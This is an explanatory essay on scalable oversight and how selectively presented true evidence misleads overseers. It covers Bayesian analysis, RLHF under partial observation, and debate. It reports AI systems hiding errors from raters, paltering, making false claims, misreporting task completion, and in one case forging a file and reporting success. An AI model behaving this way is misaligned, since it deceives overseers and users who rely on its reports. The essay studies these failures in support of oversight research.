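# Rational Overseers and Selected Evidence in Scalable Oversight

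## What a rational overseer must do with selected evidence

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may know more or perform better than the people checking them. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the aim as supervision (labels, reward signals or critiques) that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. The overseer is whoever evaluates the model's work, whether a human rater, an auditor, a judge or a weaker AI system. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the common picture as a powerful but untrusted model facing a weaker, trusted judge.

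Researchers organise this supervision in several ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training steers the first model toward outputs with high predicted ratings. In debate, two AI debaters argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training with debate made models less prone to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task). Recursive reward modeling, proposed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), uses models that have learned simpler tasks to help people grade a stronger model on a harder one. For example, if the stronger model writes a novel, another model can summarise the plot for the people grading it. In AI-assisted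 auditing, an investigator agent (a language model with tools for questioning and probing other models) searches a target model for hidden or unwanted behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models with implanted behaviours for testing such agents.

In all of these, the overseer works from material that an AI system has produced or picked out. Selection is built into debate, where, as Bowman and colleagues point out, a debater on the side of a wrong answer has an incentive to present the most compelling evidence for it. A model that quotes accurately and reports real test results can still mislead through selective presentation, that is, by choosing which truths to show. This works even with verifiable evidence, which the model can withhold but cannot fake.

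### Three passing checks

Suppose a model has written some code, and an overseer must judge whether the code is sound or flawed. The overseer starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. Each software check passes with probability 0.9 if the code is sound and 0.5 if it is flawed, independently of the other checks. The model shows the overseer three genuine passes.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that the overseer should hold afterwards, which statisticians call the posterior. It weighs how likely the evidence was under each possibility:

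P(sound | evidence) = P(evidence | sound) × P(sound) ÷ [P(evidence | sound) × P(sound) + P(evidence | flawed) × P(flawed)]

The probability of three passes out of three is 0.9³ = 0.729 if the code is sound and 0.5³ = 0.125 if it is flawed. The starting probabilities are equal and cancel, so the posterior probability that the code is sound is 0.729 ÷ (0.729 + 0.125) = 0.85. This calculation is called face-value updating because the overseer treats the three passes as if they were a random sample.

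Now suppose the model may have run more than three checks, and that it shows three passes if it has at least three and otherwise shows nothing. The overseer then learns only that at least three checks passed, which is weaker evidence. Selection-aware updating uses the probability of that event in Bayes' rule.

| Checks run | Chance of at least three passes, sound code | Chance of at least three passes, flawed code | P(sound) if the model shows three | P(sound) if it shows nothing |
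|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.500 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.945 | 0.51 | below 0.001 |

With ten checks, flawed code passes at least three about 95% of the time, so three passes are only weak evidence that the code is good. If the model keeps testing until it has three passes, it will always have three to show, and the overseer's posterior stays at the prior of 0.5.

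The table also shows what the overseer loses by ignoring the selection. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the selection-aware overseer's probability that the code is sound is 0.5, which is the true share of sound code. An overseer who takes reported passes at face value, and draws no conclusion when none are reported, ends with an average probability of 0.84 against a model that runs ten checks, although the true share is still 0.5. Economists, who call the two parties sender and receiver, have studied how receivers who treat silence with suspicion can push senders to disclose, an effect known as unravelling. They have also studied how a sender can gain by committing in advance to a reporting rule, even when the receiver makes no mistakes.

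### Four requirements

The right answer in the example depended on more than the three passes. Keep the passes and let the model run ten checks, but change its habit. If it always reports the first three checks, whatever their results, the posterior is 0.85. If it shows three passes whenever it can, the posterior is 0.51. If it lists every pass it obtained, then three passes imply seven failures, and the posterior drops below one in ten thousand. The number of checks matters in its own right, as the table shows. And somebody has to do the arithmetic. So a rational overseer needs:

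1. to update correctly on the content of the evidence;
2. to know how the sender chose it;
3. to know what evidence could have existed;
4. to be able to do the calculation.

To update on the content of evidence, an overseer needs sensible starting probabilities and a fair idea of how often flawed work would produce the same evidence. Recchia and colleagues observe that an ideal debate judge would have neutral prior beliefs and would not know which answer the untrusted model favours, and that real evaluators will often meet neither condition. In one of their studies, people researched a language model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. AI overseers can also struggle to use evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which surface accurate clues about a hidden behaviour do not always help an investigator agent, partly because the agent struggles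 to tell signal from noise or fails to turn the clues into a hypothesis.

Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* examines exactly when someone who hears a true message can simply condition on its content. The sender must be equally likely to send the message in every state of the world where it is true, a condition statisticians call "coarsening at random". The code example with five checks breaks this condition. If only checks 1, 2 and 3 passed, the model is certain to send the message "checks 1, 2 and 3 passed". If all five passed, there are ten possible trios, and a model that picks among them at random sends this one a tenth of the time. The correct answer in the example is therefore 0.66, not the 0.85 that comes from conditioning on the content alone.

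Grünwald and Halpern show that the condition rarely holds, and that in some realistic settings no way of choosing what to report could satisfy it. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) notes that it holds automatically when each state of the world allows only one true message. An AI system that chooses what to put in a report is not restricted in this way. The same paper proposes update rules for people who do not know the selection mechanism, which suggests that this knowledge is often missing.

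Knowing what evidence could have existed is harder still, because the overseer may not be able to list the possibilities beforehand. Grünwald and Halpern discuss a puzzle in which a lost soldier, Judy Benjamin, gets a partial radio message from headquarters. To interpret it properly, she would need to know everything headquarters might have said and under what conditions, which she could hardly have listed in advance. An overseer who reads that a memory test passed has much the same problem with the tests that the report leaves out. Practitioners also ask for the information that the calculation requires. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes interviews with a small sample of four people who work on responsible AI, who wanted to know an audit's coverage before relying on findings that AI agents had helped produce.

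Partial knowledge still helps. An overseer who thinks that 3, 5 and 10 checks are equally likely, whatever the state of the code, can average over the three cases and get 0.63. This average becomes unreliable if the cases don't include what the model actually did.

Grünwald and Halpern give the example of 100 people, each of whom may or may not have a disease. That makes 2¹⁰⁰ possible worlds, far too many to list, and even checking which of them fit a handful of statements can be hard. An overseer who accounts for selection must also track what the sender would have said in each world.

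Some evidence doesn't need this treatment. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives the example of a logical formula, where an AI system can prove that a solution exists by providing values that make the formula true. No such values exist for a formula without a solution, so it doesn't matter how the system searched or why it chose this answer over another. In the code example, the equivalent would be a check that flawed code can never pass. Selection matters to the extent that false claims can also have supporting evidence, as they can in most questions about whether a piece of work is good.

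Selection does not always reduce the overseer's accuracy. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) shows that selection the evaluator anticipates can make an experiment more or less accurate, depending on the shape of the data's distribution. The code example shows both effects. An overseer who sees all the results of three checks and accepts the code only if every one passed is right 80% of the time. If the model instead runs four checks and shows three passes whenever it has them, an overseer who accepts on seeing three passes and otherwise rejects is right 82% of the time. With ten checks, the figure falls to 53%. The overseer can follow this rule without knowing how many checks the model ran, but needs that number to judge how far to trust the verdict. When the model shows three passes after running four checks, the probability that the code is sound is 0.75,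 whereas taking the passes at face value gives 0.85.

### Lying, framing and obscurity

Selective presentation is easy to confuse with other ways of misleading an overseer, such as lying, but the remedies differ. A lie contains a false statement, which an overseer with access to the facts can refute. Suppose instead that a model runs ten tests and submits a file headed "Test results" that lists only three passes. Every line is true, so the omission is selection if the overseer never asked for a complete file. If the overseer's instructions required every result, the model has falsely presented the file as complete, and the omission amounts to a lie. The overseer can partly control which it is by asking "Are these all the checks you ran?", since the model must then admit the omission, refuse to answer or say something false. The question helps only if the model avoids falsehood when asked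 directly.

Framing includes all the facts but changes their order, emphasis or surroundings. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested one form of framing on five AI overseers by adding a procedural trace, a record of the steps behind the work, to the material they reviewed. The traces shifted the threshold at which some of the overseers reached their verdict, even though the contrary evidence stayed in view. However, the overseers still caught the real violations, two of the five models did not shift, and the experiment used only 19 compliance items. Because the contrary evidence was always visible, the experiment also leaves open whether a trace could hide a buried error, a case where framing is hard to distinguish from selection. If a complete log has its one failing check on line 4,000, this is framing for a reader with unlimited time, but a reader with ten minutes never reaches that line, so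 the effect is the same as if the model had left the failure out.

Obscurity is a different problem, in which the overseer has the whole argument but cannot check it. Debate researchers call such arguments obfuscated, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites work on the conditions under which debate-style methods stay sound despite them. Knowing more about how the model chose its material would not help an overseer who cannot follow it. Obscurity and selection can be hard to tell apart in consultancy, where a single AI system or person argues for one answer and a judge asks questions. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many judge errors in earlier experiments with human consultants arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. That could mean the consultant withheld the decisive passage, or buried it under so much argument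 that the judge could not weigh it. One way to tell is to give the judge the complete evidence in good order. If the error disappears, selection caused it, and if the judge is still lost, either the question was too hard to begin with or the argument made it so.

### The clever arguer

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) is a well-known informal treatment of the problem of true but selected evidence. In it, a "clever arguer" takes money to convince a buyer that a box contains a diamond. By law, the arguer may leave facts out but may not say anything false. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. Each such fact is valid evidence, so it seems that the buyer must update on it. But if boxes have enough features, an arguer could always find some that favour the client, and so could make the buyer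 believe anything.

Yudkowsky resolves this by having the buyer update both on the box's blue stamp and on the fact that a speaker who follows a particular procedure for choosing remarks chose to mention it. The Monty Hall puzzle works the same way. A contestant picks door 1 of three, and the host opens door 2, which is empty. The contestant sees the same empty room whatever rule the host follows, but the best choice depends on that rule. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, switching to door 3 is better. If the host opens door 2 regardless of what is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally good. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already found the prize, switching is a mistake.

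An earlier essay, *The Bottom Line*, describes an arguer who writes the conclusion at the bottom of the page first and then fills in the reasons above it. How the arguer chose the conclusion determines how closely it tracks the contents of the box, and reasons added afterwards cannot improve that connection. For an overseer, a model's stated conclusion is therefore only as reliable as the process that led the model to adopt it. The supporting facts may still have value, but only after the overseer corrects for how hard the model looked for them.

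A coin example shows how large the correction can be. Yudkowsky introduced it, and Zack Davis (2019) worked out the numbers in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*. A coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with equal prior probability. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. If the reporter chose those three flips in advance, the probability that the coin favours heads is 0.89. If the reporter mentions all the heads and only the heads, the other seven flips were tails and the probability is 0.06. Davis writes that a listener who knows the reporting rule cannot go wrong, but one with a mistaken belief about the rule can go badly wrong while reasoning perfectly from it. With enough flips, a reporter can choose results to suggest almost any conclusion. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time still produces about 100 tails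 in 10,000 flips, enough for a reporter to suggest that it mostly lands tails.

Davis argues that people who must filter what they say should tell others what the filter is. This has some appeal for AI oversight, since a model could state which results it left out and why, but the overseer then depends on that statement being true. Davis also distinguishes the occasional biased reporter, whom others can expose by comparison, from a situation in which the same pressures shape everyone's reports. Several copies of one model, with the same training and incentives, look much more like the second case, so asking all of them for a report would be weaker protection than it seems.

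Yudkowsky warns that this is not a reason to dismiss whatever an interested party presents. A blue stamp is still evidence. Someone who already knows a case well has no reason to think that an opponent's argument points to new evidence for their own side, so they should not discount the argument. The concern about selection applies to people who hear only one side of an unfamiliar question, as most overseers of a stronger model do.

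### Limits of computation and logic

Yudkowsky's solution assumes a listener who can reason about the speaker's procedure. Abram Demski, in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, argues that this reasoning can require more than the listener can compute, even when the procedure is so simple that the listener can predict the next statement. His argument rests on three assumptions about a listener who hears a series of claims.

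- The listener has a rich hypothesis space. It gives some probability to the speaker listing any "computably enumerable" set of statements, which is a set whose members a program can print one after another, even if no program can decide whether a given statement will ever appear.
- The listener believes the speaker to be honest. It keeps "X" apart from "the speaker claims X", and gives X probability 1 once the speaker has claimed it. The speaker may filter but does not falsify.
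- The listener's beliefs are minimally consistent, in that the probabilities of a statement and of its negation never add up to more than 1.

Suppose the speaker recites the theorems of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The listener gave this hypothesis some probability at the start, and as its predictions keep coming true, that probability can pass 50% after finitely many statements. The listener then thinks any given theorem will probably turn up eventually. Since it trusts the speaker, it must give every theorem a probability above 50%, including those it has not yet heard. Minimal consistency then requires it to give every statement that the axioms refute a probability below 50%. A program that could compute the listener's beliefs could therefore separate the theorems from the refutable statements by comparing each probability with 50%. Logicians have proved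 that no program can separate them, so no program can compute the beliefs of a listener that meets all three assumptions.

One reader of the post asked why the listener could not be wrong about what the theorems are, and give an unheard theorem a 1% chance of ever appearing. The assumptions rule this out, because the hypothesis that the speaker will list every theorem already implies that this one will appear, and standard Bayesian probability does not allow for consequences that a reasoner has not yet worked out. A more damaging objection was that the result has little to do with filtering. The difficulty comes from requiring a reasoner to grasp now everything that an endless process will ever output, and it would arise whether or not the speaker was honest. The discussion ended close to agreement on this point. The result is a limit on how rich an exact Bayesian's hypotheses can be, although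 it was found through a puzzle about filtered evidence.

One reply, *the impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, tried to give a more realistic case. Two camps of news sources each contain an unknown proportion of reliable reporters, and a reader persuaded by either camp will then believe most of its sources and disbelieve most of the other's. The post asserts that rational opinion is intractable here, and sometimes impossible to compute, but it gives no proof, and a commenter asked for one. Another commenter pointed out that if all the beliefs in a network stay away from 0 and 1, a computer can approximate the right update as closely as anyone likes in reasonable time. The post's defence was that two rival world views make it hard to tell when to switch from one to the other, which is a plausible description of reading the news but falls well short of an impossibility result.

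An approximate reasoner can avoid Demski's result by giving up conditions the proof needs. It can consider a finite list of reporting rules, as in the code example, where averaging over 3, 5 and 10 checks took a few lines of arithmetic. It can also consider a fixed set of claims instead of an endless series. But the list may still omit the rule the model is really following. If the model ran 200 checks and the overseer considered at most ten, the overseer will get the wrong answer even if its arithmetic is correct. Demski's proof also does not need a speaker too powerful for the listener to keep up with, whereas in scalable oversight the speaker usually is more capable and may choose what to show by a rule that the overseer would not think to put on the list.

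## How RLHF treats a rater who sees only part of the work

In RLHF the overseer is a rater, who typically picks the better of two attempts at a task. A reward model learns to predict these choices and gives each attempt a score. The score is a stand-in for what people want, and the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that reinforcement learning, as a strong optimiser, is likely to exploit it.

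To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how raters choose. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality:

P(s ≻ s′) = σ(β × [G(s) − G(s′)])

Here s and s′ are trajectories, complete records of two attempts, and P(s ≻ s′) is the probability that the rater prefers s. G(s) is the return, the total value of s by the rater's own standards. The positive number β measures how reliably the rater picks the better attempt. The choice is almost random when β is near zero and almost always right when β is large. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. If β is 1 and s is worth 2 more than s′, the rater prefers s about 88% of the time.

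The formula can also be used to infer returns from choices. If raters prefer s 88% of the time and β is 1, then the return of s must be about 2 higher than that of the alternative. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2023 that the full set of choice probabilities fixes the return of every trajectory up to a constant, which has no effect on which behaviour is best. However, the proof assumes that choices depend on what actually happened, so the rater has to see everything. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case where this condition failed. Raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters thought it was holding the ball and approved.

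### What training learns from a partial view

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what standard RLHF learns from a rater who sees only part of the work. They add an observation function O and a belief matrix B to the usual model. The observation function maps each trajectory s to what the rater sees, O(s), such as a log file. Different trajectories can produce the same log. The belief matrix has a row for each possible log and a column for each possible trajectory. Its entry B(s | o) is the probability the rater gives to trajectory s after seeing log o. Each row adds up to 1, but the rater need not have reached these beliefs by Bayes' rule.

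The rater values a log at the average return of the trajectories that might lie behind it, weighted by these beliefs, and chooses between logs by the Boltzmann formula. The training algorithm treats the choices as verdicts on the full trajectories. With unlimited data it therefore learns the observed return:

G_obs(s) = sum over all s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

A policy is the model's rule for choosing actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest average observed return, J_obs, although the rater cares about the average true return, J. The model cannot forge the log in this set-up, because the log depends only on what happened. It can only act so that some events never appear in the log. The set-up therefore models selective presentation without lying.

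Lang and colleagues define two errors. If a trajectory looks better than it is, the overestimation error is G_obs − G, and otherwise it is zero. If it looks worse than it is, the underestimation error is G − G_obs, and otherwise it is zero. They then define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs than the reference.
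- Overjustification: the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference, but also a lower J.

Overjustification means giving up too much to look as good as one is. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting documenting last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. The definitions of overjustification and deceptive inflation don't require intent, so a policy can count as deceptive even if the model has no representation of the rater.

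Their main theorem covers cases where training favours a policy that is not truly optimal over one that is. If the log contains no randomness, the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly optimal one. The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, average overestimation minus average underestimation equals J_obs − J. The favoured policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the optimal one, so this difference is larger for it, which requires higher overestimation, lower underestimation or both. The theorem also covers direct preference optimization, a variant of RLHF that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

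Since the proof is mostly bookkeeping, it doesn't show how often training ends up with a suboptimal policy or how much value is lost. But it generously assumes that raters are Boltzmann-rational. Lang and colleagues accept that real raters are not, and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

### When hiding an error pays

In one example, an AI agent installs graphics drivers and then may try to install CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. The rater sees only the log. The agent can add a short instruction to the CUDA command to discard any error messages. Installing the drivers is worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. Hiding a failure subtracts a further r, which measures how much the rater dislikes concealment.

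Suppose the log confirms the drivers and does not mention CUDA. Either the agent stopped after the drivers, which is worth 1, or it tried CUDA, failed and hid the error, which is worth −4 − r. If the rater gives probability h to a hidden failure, the silent log looks worth 1 − h(5 + r). A failure that appears in the log is worth −4. Hiding errors therefore pays when 1 − h(5 + r) is greater than −4, or:

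h < 5 ÷ (5 + r)

If r is 1, the model has an incentive to hide failures unless the rater is at least 83% sure that a silent log means a failure was hidden. The threshold falls to 50% if r is 5 and rises to 100% if r is 0. The table shows two cases with r = 1.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True average return, CUDA succeeds 50% of the time | Observed average return, h = 0.5 | True average return, CUDA succeeds 10% of the time | Observed average return, h = 0.9 |
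|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When CUDA installation succeeds half the time, the best policy is to try it and log any errors. Training instead favours deceptive inflation, in which the agent hides errors and the rater overvalues its work by 1.5 on average. When installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But this rater treats a log with no CUDA output as a probable cover-up, so the agent gets better ratings by trying CUDA anyway and logging the likely failure. This is overjustification, and it lowers the true reward by 3.5 on average.

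Making raters more or less suspicious of silent logs would not fix the second case, only change which mistake the agent learns. If CUDA's chance of success is above zero but below one third, the agent should stop, but no value of h makes stopping look best. This is because trying CUDA with errors hidden produces the same silent log as stopping if it fails, and a visible success if it works.

In another example, an agent installs Python and then may install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the NumPy installer prints nothing when it succeeds, so success looks the same as not trying. The agent can turn on verbose logging to prove that the installation worked, but the rater dislikes the long output. In the paper, success is worth 5, failure is worth -1 and the verbose output subtracts r. With a 50% chance of success and r = 1, a quiet installation is worth 2 on average and a verbose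 one 1.5.

If the rater thinks a silent log has more than a 30% chance of meaning a quiet success, training favours an agent that skips NumPy and gets credit for installing it. Below 30%, training favours verbose logging. It never favours the quiet installation, which is what the rater wants, because skipping NumPy produces the same silent log without any risk of a visible error.

Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by training small reward models on the choices of a simulated rater. The results matched the theory exactly for CUDA and in all but four settings for NumPy. The simulated rater was built to follow their formula, so the match confirms the derivation but is not evidence about people.

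### A rater who knows the policy

An appendix to the paper describes a rater who knows the exact policy, knows how the environment works and is an ideal Bayesian. For such a rater, J_obs equals J for every policy, so training does not reward the policy for misleading the rater.

The CUDA example shows why. This rater's h depends on the policy. If the agent always stops after the drivers, h is 0 and a silent log is worth 1. If the agent always tries CUDA and hides errors, h is 1 and the same log is worth −5. With h at 1, the observed return from hiding errors in the first case in the table falls from 4.5 to its true value of 3, below the 3.5 from logging them.

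More generally, if a Bayesian averages their later estimates over everything they might see, they get back the estimate they started with. Someone who knows the policy and the environment can work out the policy's average return before looking at any log. As Lang and colleagues observe, this rater could give correct feedback without seeing anything. This limits the result's practical value, because such a rater would already know what the ratings were supposed to reveal. The result also holds only on average, so the rater can still misjudge an individual log if the policy hides errors only some of the time.

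The result assumes an overseer who meets all four requirements for rationality. This ideal Bayesian knows the policy, and therefore how the evidence was selected; knows the environment, and therefore what evidence could have existed; updates correctly on the content; and can do the calculation. Lang and colleagues call the assumptions unrealistic, and no human rater meets them. The policy is spread across the weights of a neural network, and nobody can read a rule for hiding errors from those weights. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which priming people to believe different things about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. Raters therefore use beliefs about the policy, but an experimenter can shift those beliefs while the policy stays the same. Raters also cannot do the calculation. The CUDA example has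 only eight possible trajectories, whereas a real log may run to thousands of lines, and Lang and Forré consider it unrealistic that people form probabilities over entire sequences of events.

A standard reward model gives the same log the same score whichever policy produced it, which is a problem even with a perfect rater. Suppose raters judge an early version of a model, when it rarely hides errors. They rightly treat logs that mention no errors leniently, and the reward model learns this leniency. Training then makes hidden errors more common, but logs that mention no errors keep their high score until new ratings come in.

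Lang and colleagues give an example in which no set of ratings can make training favor the best action. An agent can choose action a, b or c. Action c is the best, but it occasionally produces the same outcome as a. Otherwise, its outcome looks the same to the rater as b's. If the reward model scores that shared appearance above a's outcome, training picks b, which produces the appearance every time. If it scores a's outcome higher, training picks a.

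### Correcting for the rater's beliefs

Lang and colleagues propose changing the algorithm instead of the rater. If developers knew the belief matrix B, they could look for a reward function whose belief-weighted averages explain the rater's choices. In the robot example, developers who knew that the rater thought the hand was holding the ball could interpret the approval as a preference for grasping. This approach requires developers to know how the rater interprets each piece of evidence.

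Even when B is known exactly, several reward functions can fit the ratings equally well. Lang and colleagues define the ambiguity as the set of changes to the return that some reward function could produce and that average to zero under the rater's beliefs for every possible log. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to discard errors. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, adding 100 to the value of success with errors discarded and subtracting 100 from the value of ordinary success would leave every rating unchanged. An agent trained on that reward function would hide its errors. In some cases, a reward function that fits the ratings can lead to a worse policy than the uncorrected method does. The NumPy example has no ambiguity, so the correction recovers the true return.

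The corrected method found the best policy in three of four simulated test cases drawn from the two examples, while the uncorrected method found it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain.

They also prove that if there is no ambiguity and the developers' version of B is slightly wrong, the error in the inferred return is at most proportional to the error in B. This is encouraging, because developers will never know B exactly. But the result applies only to small errors, and the constant of proportionality can be large when two quite different return functions lead to nearly the same ratings.

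Lang and Forré try to make the approach more realistic. In their version, the rater thinks in terms of features, such as "the hand grasped the ball", and has a belief about how strongly each is present. Developers need only a model that "covers" the rater's, not the rater's exact list of features. Such a model can represent every return function and pattern of feedback that the rater's true beliefs allow. Lang and Forré suggest building one from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, in the hope that a linear translation could turn these into human concepts. Their paper is theoretical and leaves tests of the idea to later work.

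### Misled raters and missing failures

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on human raters. The researchers trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asked people to judge the results before and after RLHF. The raters had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program. RLHF raised their approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct work barely changed. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. For wrong programs, it rose from 30% to 48%.

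Some of this was selective presentation, as the trained model picked out real fragments of the passage that supported a wrong answer. It also made up quotations and statistics, which is lying. For the programming task, Wen and colleagues had noticed that raters usually wrote a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. After training, even wrong programs could pass every test a rater wrote, and the code was harder to read.

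These numbers may be unreliable. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), examined the code and found that the reward model for the question-answering task never saw the passage. The model in training saw only a shortened version, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to find the answer. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and could raise its score mainly by learning to be persuasive. They fixed one of the question-answering set-ups by giving both models the full text, and also switched to a newer language model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up.

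The model learned to be accurate once its overseer could see the passage, but missing information alone does not explain the original result. When Chandna and colleagues put the missing-text problems back into their newer set-up, the model learned very little and the reward hacking did not return. The improvement in accuracy is therefore weaker support for Lang and colleagues than it may seem. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or repair the other two set-ups, and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues' figures still show that those models misled raters, but they are a poor guide to the size of the effect in ordinary RLHF.

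*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about omission. It compared two small Llama models before and after RLHF for user satisfaction. The models worked as shopping assistants for buyers who could see only the price of each product. After RLHF, the models did 57.8% more paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its high risks. The average loss to the buyer associated with paltering also nearly doubled, making it the most harmful of the four behaviours studied.

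False statements increased too. When a product lacked the feature the buyer wanted, one of the models claimed the product had it 68% of the time after RLHF, up from 12%. On a broader set of tasks, paltering rose by only 7.9%. An AI judge did the labelling, and human labellers agreed with each other only weakly about what counted, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The trained models came from an earlier project, *RLHS* (2025), which distinguishes hidden information from people's mistaken predictions about how things will turn out. Both problems can affect a buyer who rates the assistant before using the product.

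Recent studies of AI agents have compared what models report with records of what they did. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated apps, with added pressures such as broken files or conflicting orders. Among the runs it could decide, an AI auditor judged the reports misleading in 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra and none for Claude Opus 5. The auditor also separated false claims from concealment, which means leaving out an important fact that the model knows and should have reported. Of the 414 misleading runs that it could classify, 343 involved false claims and 69 involved concealment. In one concealment case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add some songs to a playlist and remove others. It added the songs but gave up on the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility, then marked the task complete and reported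 only the additions.

On this evidence, selective reporting occurs much less often than false reporting, at least under pressure. Its true share may be higher, because concealment is harder to spot. The auditor has to establish what the model knew and what it should have disclosed.

Unsupported claims are common in ordinary use as well. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them, 69% overstated the success of the work, sometimes alongside genuine edits and passing checks. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users reported and finds that the agent misrepresented its own actions in 10.3% of them. These figures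 do not separate omissions from other kinds of misreporting.

These agent studies do not compare models before and after RLHF, so they cannot show that training on approval caused the behaviour. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) offers two possible explanations. Training may emphasise answers that look helpful and complete over answers grounded in evidence, and agents may see tool failures only as brief messages with no penalty attached. A case from Zhang and colleagues shows how scoring can add to the problem. A user asked for a return label to be forwarded to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another wrote its own file, sent it under the original name and reported that it had forwarded the label. The second agent received the higher score for completing the task.

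## The judge that debate's theorems assume

A rater in RLHF who gets an incomplete log has nobody to ask about what it leaves out. Debate adds an opponent with a reason to point out the omission. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe a game with five steps:

1. Two AI debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
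4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. Training rewards each debater for winning, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting. If it does, both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can, and developers can use the trained model's answers without running a debate each time.

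"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped at an earlier statement could have chosen wrongly, so the debate continues until one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, and the judge relies on each side having picked its strongest reply at every turn.

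### Counting primes with a weak judge

To find out how much a limited judge could oversee, Irving and colleagues replace the human with H, a program that reads the question and the debate and outputs 1 or 0. H's running time can grow no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

Suppose Alice makes one statement x in favour of answering yes to a question q, and Bob makes one reply y. Alice can force a win exactly when:

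∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, there is a statement x that the judge accepts whatever reply y Bob gives. Longer debates add more alternating quantifiers: ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ and so on. If the number of rounds can grow as a power of the question's length, these formulas cover every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. So for each such problem there is a fast judge for which perfect play produces the right answer. Without debaters, a fast judge can handle only problems it can solve alone, and with a single debater it can handle only those whose solutions it can check.

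For example, suppose Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She must then give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to seven. The true counts are four for 1 to 8 and two for 9 to 16, so at least one of hers must be false. If she says four and three, Bob challenges the upper half. She then says there is one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob challenges 13 to 16, and then 15 to 16, until Alice claims that 15 is prime. The judge checks that one number and Alice loses. If she had said six at the start, Bob would have had no winning challenge. Each challenge halves the range, so a range of a trillion numbers needs only about 40 challenges.

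### What the judge leaves to the opponent

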